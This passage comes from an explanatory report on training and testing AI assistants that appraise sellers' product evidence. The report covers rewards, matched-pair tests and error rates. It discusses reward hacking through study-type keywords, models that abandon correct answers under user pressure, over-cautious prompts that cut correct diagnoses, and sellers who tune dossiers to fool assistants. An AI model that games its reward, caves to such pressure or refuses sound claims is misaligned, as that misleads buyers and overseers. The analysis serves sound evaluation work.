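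Wang and colleagues also put an irrelevant passage before the reasoning in the training examples. Average accuracy fell by 16 points with full reasoning and by 9 points when they gradually dropped the reasoning. This robustness could matter for vendor pages, which contain plenty of irrelevant text, though they used one fixed passage rather than sales copy.

Reinforcement learning is another option, but it seems to help only if the model can already do part of the task. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models of three sizes complete descriptions of invented systems with ten variables. The models answered questions such as how likely one event would be if someone forced another to happen, and a program computed the exact answers. Some models reasoned in writing and earned a reward for coming within one percentage point of the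 exact answer. Others learned by fine-tuning to state the answer directly.

Among models with at least 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning did better on questions about what tends to occur together and what an intervention would do, but worse on questions about how things might have gone differently. It did worse on all three types of question for models with 3 billion parameters, which stopped reasoning. Where it worked, it reduced a mistake that matters to buyers, which is treating people who happen to use a product as if they had been made to use it. But the models received every probability they needed, so they practised the calculation and not the search for unmentioned confounders.

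### Rewarding the type of study

*Med-R³* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains models that search medical literature and bases part of their reward on the quality of the evidence they retrieve. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, assigns each document to one of six levels by study type, with level 1 the most credible. In one stage of training, part of the reward is 7 minus the level, averaged across the retrieved documents. A search that returns one document at level 1 and one at level 5 therefore scores (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4 on this part.

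For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the full Med-R³ method raised average accuracy on medical benchmarks from 29% to 56%. Without the reward for evidence levels, accuracy reached 54%. That reward seems to have helped a little, but the benchmarks test whether a model can answer medical questions, not whether it can appraise a study. Med-R³ teaches a model to retrieve higher-ranked kinds of evidence, which is useful before appraisal.

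Study type is easy to check and predicts quality on average. But if an assistant were also rewarded for naming the study type and grading the evidence accordingly, it could earn most of that reward by learning that "randomised, double-blind" means strong and "observational" means weak. It would then rate Prevagen's subgroup results above the stricter maths software study. A seller could also raise the grade by using the right words. GRADE starts with study type too, but most of its assessment comes after that step.

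### Where the correct answers could come from

Biologists can look up the result of a hidden experiment, but most vendors' claims have no such record. A trainer has at least four possible sources of answers, and each tends to fail in a different way. One is the matched pair, two versions of the same evidence that differ only in whether a given flaw is present.

| Source | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
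| Simulated worlds with known causes | High at first, then almost nothing per case | The flaws appear only in forms that the programmer thought of |
| Matched pairs with an inserted flaw | A careful edit and a check for each pair | The model learns to spot the editing |
| Expert grades | Up to several hours of trained work per study, ideally by two people | The model learns the experts' habits, including their mistakes |
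| Later trials that settled the claim | Little if the trial exists, but years of work if it does not | The few products with good trials are unusual, and the model may remember the result |

Simulation is the only source that gives the true effect and can produce any number of cases. A programmer could start with ACED's worlds and add a simulated seller who runs many analyses and publishes the best one. The weakness is realism. If the simulation's dishonest sellers hide outcomes but never choose misleading comparison groups, the model will learn to look only for hidden outcomes. The programmer also has to choose what share of products work, and the model's probabilities will depend on that choice.

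Matched pairs can start from real documents, as Boutron's edited cancer abstracts did. They make it hard for a model to earn a reward by relying on topic, length or study type, which are the same in both versions. But the edits have to be thorough, and those GPT-4o made to produce neutral versions of other abstracts may not have been. A pair also shows only that the flawed version deserves less belief, not how much less. If the flawed version is always the edited one, a model could succeed by recognising the editor's style, so rewriting both versions would help.

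Expert grades cover a wide variety of real evidence, but the trained reviewers in *ROBOTO2* agreed with a kappa of only 0.40. A strictly proper reward does not solve this problem, because it teaches the model to predict the reviewers' grades. If reviewers wrongly marked one sound trial in five as flawed, the model would get the highest expected reward by giving sound trials an 80% chance of being sound. If most reviewers rated company-funded studies too harshly, the model would learn to do the same. The grades also describe the quality of the evidence, not whether the product works.

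Later trials come closest to what a buyer wants to know. The Illinois wellness trial, for example, could supply the correct answer for brochures that promise large savings. But it took years and involved thousands of employees, and few products are tested this way. Those that are tested are probably unusually promising or controversial. A trial can also miss a real benefit, so a statistically insignificant result should not count as proof that the product failed. And a model trained on text about CAST can reject the heart-rhythm drugs from memory without weighing the evidence. Hiding the names helps, as does using trials that appeared after the model's training text ends.

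These methods have different enough weaknesses that combining them makes sense. Simulations could teach a model to calculate the effects of selection, and matched pairs could teach it to find the flaw in realistic prose. Later trials are so scarce that they are probably more useful for checking the model's probabilities than for training it.

### One training item, from evidence to reward

The following item is an illustration, with invented numbers. A simulated vendor sells desk lamps and claims that they reduce headaches.

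1. The program decides at random whether the lamp works. In this simulation, 20% of products do.
2. It simulates a randomised trial. Each outcome has an 80% chance of a significant benefit if the lamp works and a 2.5% chance if it does not, as in the Prevagen calculation.
3. It writes a brochure saying that staff with the lamp had significantly fewer headaches in a randomised trial. (It discards any trial with no favourable result to advertise.)
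4. It adds a trial register entry. In the sound version, headaches are the only outcome. In the flawed version, the entry lists ten outcomes, and the vendor has published only the best.
5. The model reads everything and states the probability that the lamp works.

The earlier formula gives correct answers of 89% for the sound version and 53% for the flawed one. Suppose the model reads the flawed version and answers 89%, but the lamp does not work. The reward is 1 − 0.89² = 0.21, whereas an answer of 53% would have earned 0.72. If the lamp did work, 89% would earn 0.99 and 53% would earn 0.78. The wrong answer can therefore earn more than the right one on a single item, and the model learns the right one only over many items. The table gives the average rewards.

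| The model's approach | Sound version | Flawed version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes both (89% and 89%) | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Doubts both (53% and 53%) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Ignores all sellers' evidence (20% and 20%) | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Reads only "randomised trial" (71% and 71%) | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Checks the register (89% and 53%) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Believing every claim and doubting every claim score the same, so this reward does not push the model towards suspicion. However, the fourth row shows that a model using only the study type comes within about 0.03 of the best possible average, so training might stop there, leaving a model that scores well without having learned to weigh evidence. Including more pairs with larger gaps between the correct answers would increase the reward gained from reading the register.

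### Rewarding the answer or the reasoning

The reward in this example depends only on the final probability. This makes the reward simple and hard to game, because fluent reasoning does not raise it if the probability is wrong. The trainers also don't have to pay experts to grade every step, and the model is free to find methods they did not think of.

But a user deciding whether to trust a recommendation needs reasons they can check, and rewarding only the answer may not produce them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that, after training with rewards for correct answers, the written reasoning had less influence on the answer in 19 of 40 reasoning tasks and became less verifiable in 17. Similarly, ACED's agents often found a working repair without correctly explaining the cause. An assistant trained on answers alone could give a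 sensible 53% for the lamp and then a reason that had not influenced that estimate.

Med-R³ rewards a model's reasoning partly by comparing it with reference answers written by another model, including how similar they are in meaning. This helped on medical questions, but with a seller's evidence it could reward an assistant just for sounding like a careful reviewer. For example, a model might learn to mention confounding in every answer because most reference answers mention it.

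A compromise is to reward the final probability and add a smaller reward for facts that a program can check. In the lamp example, the model could be required to report how many outcomes the register lists and how many have published results. Many of RoB 2's questions are about similar facts, such as how many people dropped out. A wrong count would lose the smaller reward even if the probability happened to be right, and a long passage about bias would earn nothing extra. The model could still report the facts correctly without using them. To test for this, a trainer could change the register from ten outcomes to one and see whether the probability rises.

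## Checking whether an assistant has the skill

After training, a developer has to find out whether a model weighs evidence or has learned a shortcut, such as trusting every randomised trial. Accuracy, the share of claims the model judges correctly, combines two errors that harm users in different ways: accepting a claim the evidence doesn't support and rejecting one it does. A model can score well on accuracy and still make one of these errors in most of the cases where it is possible.

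### Two rates instead of one

Suppose a test contains 1,000 sellers' claims, 700 with flawed evidence and 300 with sound evidence. An assistant that rejects every claim catches every flaw and is 70% accurate, although it never helps anyone buy anything. Two separate rates expose the problem:

sensitivity = flawed claims rejected ÷ all flawed claims

specificity = sound claims accepted ÷ all sound claims

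The assistant that rejects everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. (Definitions vary. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, uses "sensitivity" for the share of valid claims that a model accepts.)

To compare the harm from each error, we assume that the products with flawed evidence do nothing and the others work, although in reality a good product can have a bad study behind it. Each rejected sound claim costs the user $200 in lost benefit. The table gives the total loss over 1,000 claims for two different costs of a bad purchase.

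| Assistant | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Loss if a bad purchase costs $100 | Loss if it costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 30% | $70,000 | $350,000 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 0% | 70% | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Suspicious | 95% | 45% | 80% | $36,500 | $50,500 |
| Balanced | 80% | 80% | 80% | $26,000 | $82,000 |

The balanced assistant accepts 140 flawed claims and rejects 60 sound ones, so when a bad purchase costs $100, its loss is 140 × $100 + 60 × $200 = $26,000. The suspicious assistant has the same accuracy but loses $10,500 more. If a bad purchase costs $500, perhaps because the user also puts off a proper treatment, the suspicious assistant is better. A developer should therefore publish the rates of both errors, because the right balance between them may differ between products such as desk lamps and medicines.

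The share of rejections that are mistakes also depends on how many of the claims are flawed. In this test, about 10% of the balanced assistant's rejections are mistakes. If only 100 of the 1,000 claims were flawed, the assistant would reject 80 flawed claims and 180 sound ones at the same sensitivity and specificity, so 69% of its rejections would be mistakes.

### Valid claims, invalid claims and pressure

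*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies this separation to 5,147 short cases. Some describe valid designs, such as randomised trials and lotteries, and others contain traps such as confounding. In one case, golfers who use a particular brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience and train harder. A good answer names the problem, asks for the missing comparison (for instance, whether the balls were assigned at random among players of similar skill), and declines to endorse the claim until that information arrives. A model can't earn credit by saying only that "more research is needed".

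The table combines two of their experiments. The middle columns come from 100 cases, half valid and half invalid. The last two columns come from 304 other cases, in which a follow-up message challenged the model's answer.

| Model | Invalid claims rejected | Valid claims accepted | Correct before the challenge | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 90% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 98% | 62% |
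| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 90% | 62% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60% | 97% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 96% | 40% | 82% | 21% |

Claude Haiku 3.5 did very well on the invalid claims but rejected 30 of the 50 valid ones, a failure that a score based only on invalid claims would miss. With only 50 valid claims tested, its true acceptance rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 55%. The cases also seem easy, since GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model than today's best, got all 100 right.

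Pressure changed the ranking completely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned three-quarters of its correct answers, while GPT-3.5 improved because it corrected all its mistakes and abandoned only a fifth of its correct answers. When a question has two possible answers, disputing the wrong one reveals the right one, so a model that never changed its answers would fail too. A fair test therefore needs both correct and incorrect challenges. A buyer's assistant would face incorrect challenges from users already won over by the product and correct ones from users who have spotted a real mistake.

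In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) used 1,000 cases from the same collection to examine how a model's answer relates to its reasoning. A second model, which does not see the correct answer, checks whether the written steps support the conclusion. The five models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, detected 77% to 91% of the flaws but often endorsed the claim anyway. *RAudit* reports that this happened with about half of the detected flaws. *CausalT5k* treats the same percentages as shares of all cases, which would put the figure between half and two-thirds of the detected flaws. In either case, a test that graded only the critique would pass many models that give bad advice.

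Social pressure turned 30% of correct causal answers into wrong ones, compared with 2% of correct answers to maths problems. A model can redo a sum, but it has fewer ways to check its answer when someone says that an expert disagrees about a confounder.

*RAudit* is meant to score valid and invalid claims separately, but Chang and Geng describe every one of the 1,000 causal cases as containing a trap, so their main results provide little evidence about whether models wrongly reject valid claims. The audit also checks only for consistency, so it cannot find errors in reasoning that is consistent but wrong. For this reason, no form of criticism produced a correct answer from any model in 51 cases.

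### A cautious prompt and what it costs

One easy way to make an assistant more careful is to have it list the missing evidence before it answers. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested this on four recent models with 300 medical questions each, many of them with important details removed. Afrasyab prompted each model to list the evidence present and missing, judge whether it was sufficient, and avoid a firm diagnosis or treatment if it was not.

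GPT-5.4-nano judged 49.3% of the ordinary answers to be unsafely overconfident, compared with 24.7% of the answers given with the new prompt, a fall of 24.6 points. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers and found a fall of only 13.1 points.

Physicians' ratings helped explain the gap. In a sample of 66 answers, the first judge flagged all six that most of the physicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones. Its sensitivity was therefore 100% and its specificity 55%, much like the suspicious assistant above. With only six unsafe answers, the true sensitivity could be as low as 61%. The two physicians whose ratings Afrasyab considered reliable agreed with Sonnet on each of 46 answers that GPT-5.4-nano called unsafe and Sonnet called safe.

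The first judge's figures can't be corrected for false alarms with a single error rate, because that rate must depend on the kind of answer being graded. A judge that always flagged 45% of safe answers would flag at least 45% of all answers, but this one flagged 24.7% with the new prompt. A developer who uses a model to grade an assistant should therefore have people check a sample under each prompt or version being compared.

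Counting overconfident answers also rewards a model for refusing to answer. Afrasyab checked for this with cases that contained all the necessary information and had a known diagnosis.

| Model | Fall in overconfident answers (first judge) | Fall in correct diagnoses on complete cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43 points | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 points | 58 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 points | 2 points |
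| Grok 4.3 | 6 points | 10 points |

With the same prompt, GPT-5.5's accuracy barely fell, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 75% to 17%. The pooled drop was 30 points, but the average of the four models' drops was 19, so Gemini must have accounted for more than a quarter of the cases. The results for each model are therefore better to use than the pooled figure, though a single automated judge decided which answers were correct.

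The cautious prompt changed the substance of the models' answers as well as their format. With the same headings but an instruction to commit to an answer, 80% of answers were overconfident, compared with 23% for the cautious version. Afrasyab's questions were about diagnosis, not products, but a developer who adds a similar prompt to a shopping assistant should still expect its drawbacks to differ between models and should measure them on sound dossiers.

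### A test built from matched pairs

Matched pairs, which could help to train an assistant, can also test it. Each pair contains a sound and a flawed version of the same evidence, with the same product, length and style. One set of pairs measures both sensitivity (how often the assistant catches the flaw) and specificity (how often it accepts the sound version). Varying the strength of the flaw also shows whether the assistant discounts the evidence by the right amount.

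The table outlines such a test for a sleep aid. Every version reports a significant benefit, and the percentages show how confident a well-informed reader should be that the product works, starting from 20%. They use the same invented assumptions as earlier examples. For confounding, they also assume that a useless product would look good 20% of the time in the moderate version and 60% in the severe one.

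| Flaw | Absent | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Chance decided who got the product (89%) | Users chose it, but had slept as badly as non-users beforehand (50%) | Users chose it and already slept better (25%) |
| Selective reporting | The register lists one outcome (89%) | It lists ten, and the seller published one (53%) | It lists thirty, and the seller published one (32%) |
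| Surrogate endpoint | The trial measured sleep (89%) | It measured melatonin, which 10% of useless products raise (69%) | It measured melatonin, which 60% of useless products raise (27%) |

For each version, the tester records the assistant's critique, its stated probability that the product works, and whether it buys. Suppose the product costs $30 and would be worth $75 to the user if it worked. Buying makes sense when the probability exceeds 30 ÷ 75, or 40%, so the assistant should buy in the first two columns and decline in the last. If it names the flaw in a moderate version and then refuses to buy, it has discounted the evidence too much. If it names a severe flaw and buys anyway, it has made the error that other models made on the spin pairs.

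Matched pairs also expose a model that reacts only to words. Say an ordinary test has 100 flawed and 100 sound dossiers, and the word "observational" appears in 80 of the flawed ones and 20 of the sound ones. A model that rejects every dossier containing the word would seem skilled, with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. But if both versions in every matched pair contain the word, or neither does, the model gives both the same answer and gets exactly one of them right.

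| Model | Ordinary test | Matched pairs, single dossiers right | Matched pairs, both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts only to "observational" | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Rejects everything | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Judges each dossier correctly 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 64% |

The last row assumes that the model's errors on the two versions are independent. The column for both versions is the most useful score because a model that relies on a fixed habit scores zero there.

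A model could pass the confounding row of the sleep-aid test by looking for the word "randomised", so a better pair would give both studies the same label. Both could be observational, one in which a scheduled upgrade determined which offices got the product first and one in which employees chose for themselves. Or both could be randomised trials, one that counted every participant and one that dropped the people who stopped taking the product. The tester could also pair a sound observational study with a flawed randomised one, so that a model relying on those labels would get every dossier wrong.

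Some pairs should differ only in a detail that is irrelevant to the claim, such as the city where the trial took place. If the recommendation changes between the two versions, the assistant is reacting to the edit or answering inconsistently. The test also needs a large enough set of pairs for each type of flaw. If an assistant gets both versions right in 64% of pairs, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 100 pairs and 5 with 400.

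### Answers from later trials

The correct answers in a simulated pair come from the simulation's own assumptions, so a developer should also test the assistant on real products. Medicine has cases in which a later trial settled whether a treatment worked. A medical reversal occurs when rigorous study finds that an accepted treatment is no better than what it replaced, or is worse. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* cites an estimate by Prasad and Cifu that about 13% of one year's articles on medical practice in the *New England Journal of Medicine* were reversals.

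Its main example is opening blocked heart arteries in patients with stable chest pain. Doctors long considered this obviously worth doing, until two trials, COURAGE and later ISCHEMIA, undermined that view. A tester could give an assistant only the evidence that existed before COURAGE and ask how likely the treatment was to help.

Such a test should include treatments that later trials confirmed, or an assistant that rejects every claim would get a perfect score. A reversal doesn't prove that the earlier evidence was weak, because a well-supported claim will sometimes turn out to be false. The tester should therefore compare stated probabilities with outcomes over many cases rather than marking each answer right or wrong.

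The larger difficulty is that COURAGE, like CAST, is probably in current models' training data, so they may remember the result. Changing the names helps only a little when the disease and the design reveal the treatment. OpenAI avoided this problem in Bio-Probe, a test of whether models can predict the results of biology experiments. Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly. A model cannot have memorised unpublished results, but 21 cases are too few to tell good models from slightly better ones.

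Companies hold many more unpublished results than academics do. An advertising platform that runs thousands of randomised experiments could set some aside, show an assistant only the comparison of users who saw the advert with those who did not, and score the assistant's estimate against the experimental result. The platform would have a stake in the results, so someone else would need to choose the cases.

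Reversals can also test how an assistant searches. Just after COURAGE, a search would have returned more papers for the procedure than against it, because the older literature was much larger. An assistant that counts papers would have wrongly favored the procedure. The tester can recreate those conditions by limiting the search to what was available a year after the trial.

### Answers from experts

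Most sellers' claims are never tested in a later trial, so a tester may have to ask experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of AI safety research proposals, shows how much work it takes to get experts to agree. Researchers scored proposals individually, discussed disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Agreement rose from 53% before the discussions to 68% for revised judgements in which the researchers had strong confidence. Baig and colleagues measured this agreement against the scores of a different pair of researchers, so the rise was not simply due to partners persuading each other. Keeping only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised estimated agreement to 77%.

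The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the 92 pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Most other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though those two were among the strongest on general agent tests. Baig and colleagues caution that 92 pairs are too few to show much about how the models rank.

These results are a reason not to let a model write the answer key unsupervised, though they come from a task with no settled answers. Experts who prefer one research proposal to another are partly predicting which ideas will succeed. Much of appraising a finished trial is more factual, so models may do better at it than *TASTE* suggests.

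Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SoundnessBench to test whether models can tell if a research plan is methodologically sound. They used reviewers' comments as a cheaper source of expert judgement, deriving labels for 1,099 real proposals, then had experts judge 327 of them from the proposal alone. This matters because a reviewer may have relied on information that the model never sees. A tester who took labels from published appraisals of sellers' trials would have the same problem and could use the same check.

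Experts are most useful for questions that only they can answer, such as whether a marker is a fair substitute for the outcome. If experts still disagree after discussion, the tester can keep the case and accept any probability within the range of their answers, because deleting all such cases would make the test easier than the actual job.

### When sellers adapt

A seller who knows how an assistant appraises evidence can write material to pass the appraisal. Some ways of passing are good for everyone, such as registering a trial in advance and publishing every outcome. But a seller might instead do something much easier, such as adding the phrase "adjusted for confounders", describing a customer survey as a "real-world study", or listing the limitations the assistant usually mentions so that it treats them as addressed.

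Sellers can also test many versions of a dossier, because they can use the same public assistant as their customers. If the assistant catches a flawed dossier 80% of the time and a seller writes ten versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, assuming the results are independent. The real figure would be lower because the versions resemble one another, but a sensitivity measured on untuned dossiers would still overstate how often the assistant catches tuned ones.

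Keeping the test items secret helps for a while, but sellers can learn a lot from the assistant's decisions. The table compares three further checks.

| Check | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out flaw types: train on some flaws and test on others | An assistant that has memorised particular flaws | Tricks that the testers did not think of |
| Rewritten dossiers: change the wording and keep the evidence | An assistant that responds to phrasing, order or tone | False data, or trials that nobody can find |
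| Spot checks after deployment: appraise a random sample of real decisions in full | New tactics, and products unlike those in the test | Rare errors, and flaws that the checkers also miss |

A developer could leave one type of flaw, such as regression to the mean, out of the training examples and then test the assistant on it. People tend to buy a back-pain remedy when their pain is at its worst, and most would improve somewhat without it. An assistant that understands why a comparison group is needed should still notice this. Failure would be a serious warning, because sellers can switch to whichever flaw the assistant has not learned. Success on one new flaw would be weaker evidence, because the assistant's general training text may have covered that flaw.

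Rewriting works best as a test when the rewriter aims to get flawed evidence accepted. A second model can produce many versions of a flawed dossier, without changing any fact, and keep those that the assistant accepts. The tester then reports the share of flawed dossiers with at least one accepted version. Sound dossiers can be rewritten in the same way to check whether clumsy wording leads the assistant to reject good evidence, which would penalise small companies without a marketing department.

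Spot checks have to cover rejected products as well as purchases, because a user may eventually complain about a useless sleep aid but will never know about a good one that the assistant turned down. The balanced assistant from the first example accepts 380 claims and rejects 620. If checkers appraised 100 of each, they would expect to find about 37 flawed claims among the accepted ones and 10 sound claims among the rejected ones. Applying those rates to all the claims gives 0.37 × 380 = 141 flawed claims accepted and 0.10 × 620 = 62 sound claims rejected, close to the true 140 and 60.

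The number of checks limits what they can find. If 2% of an assistant's purchases rest on a new trick, 100 random checks have an 87% chance of including at least one. If the share is 0.1%, the chance is about 10%. A seller who targets a small group of users could therefore escape notice for a long time, so some checks should go to products whose sales through the assistant have suddenly risen. Those checks need a separate count, because including them in the assistant's overall error rate would make it look worse than it is.
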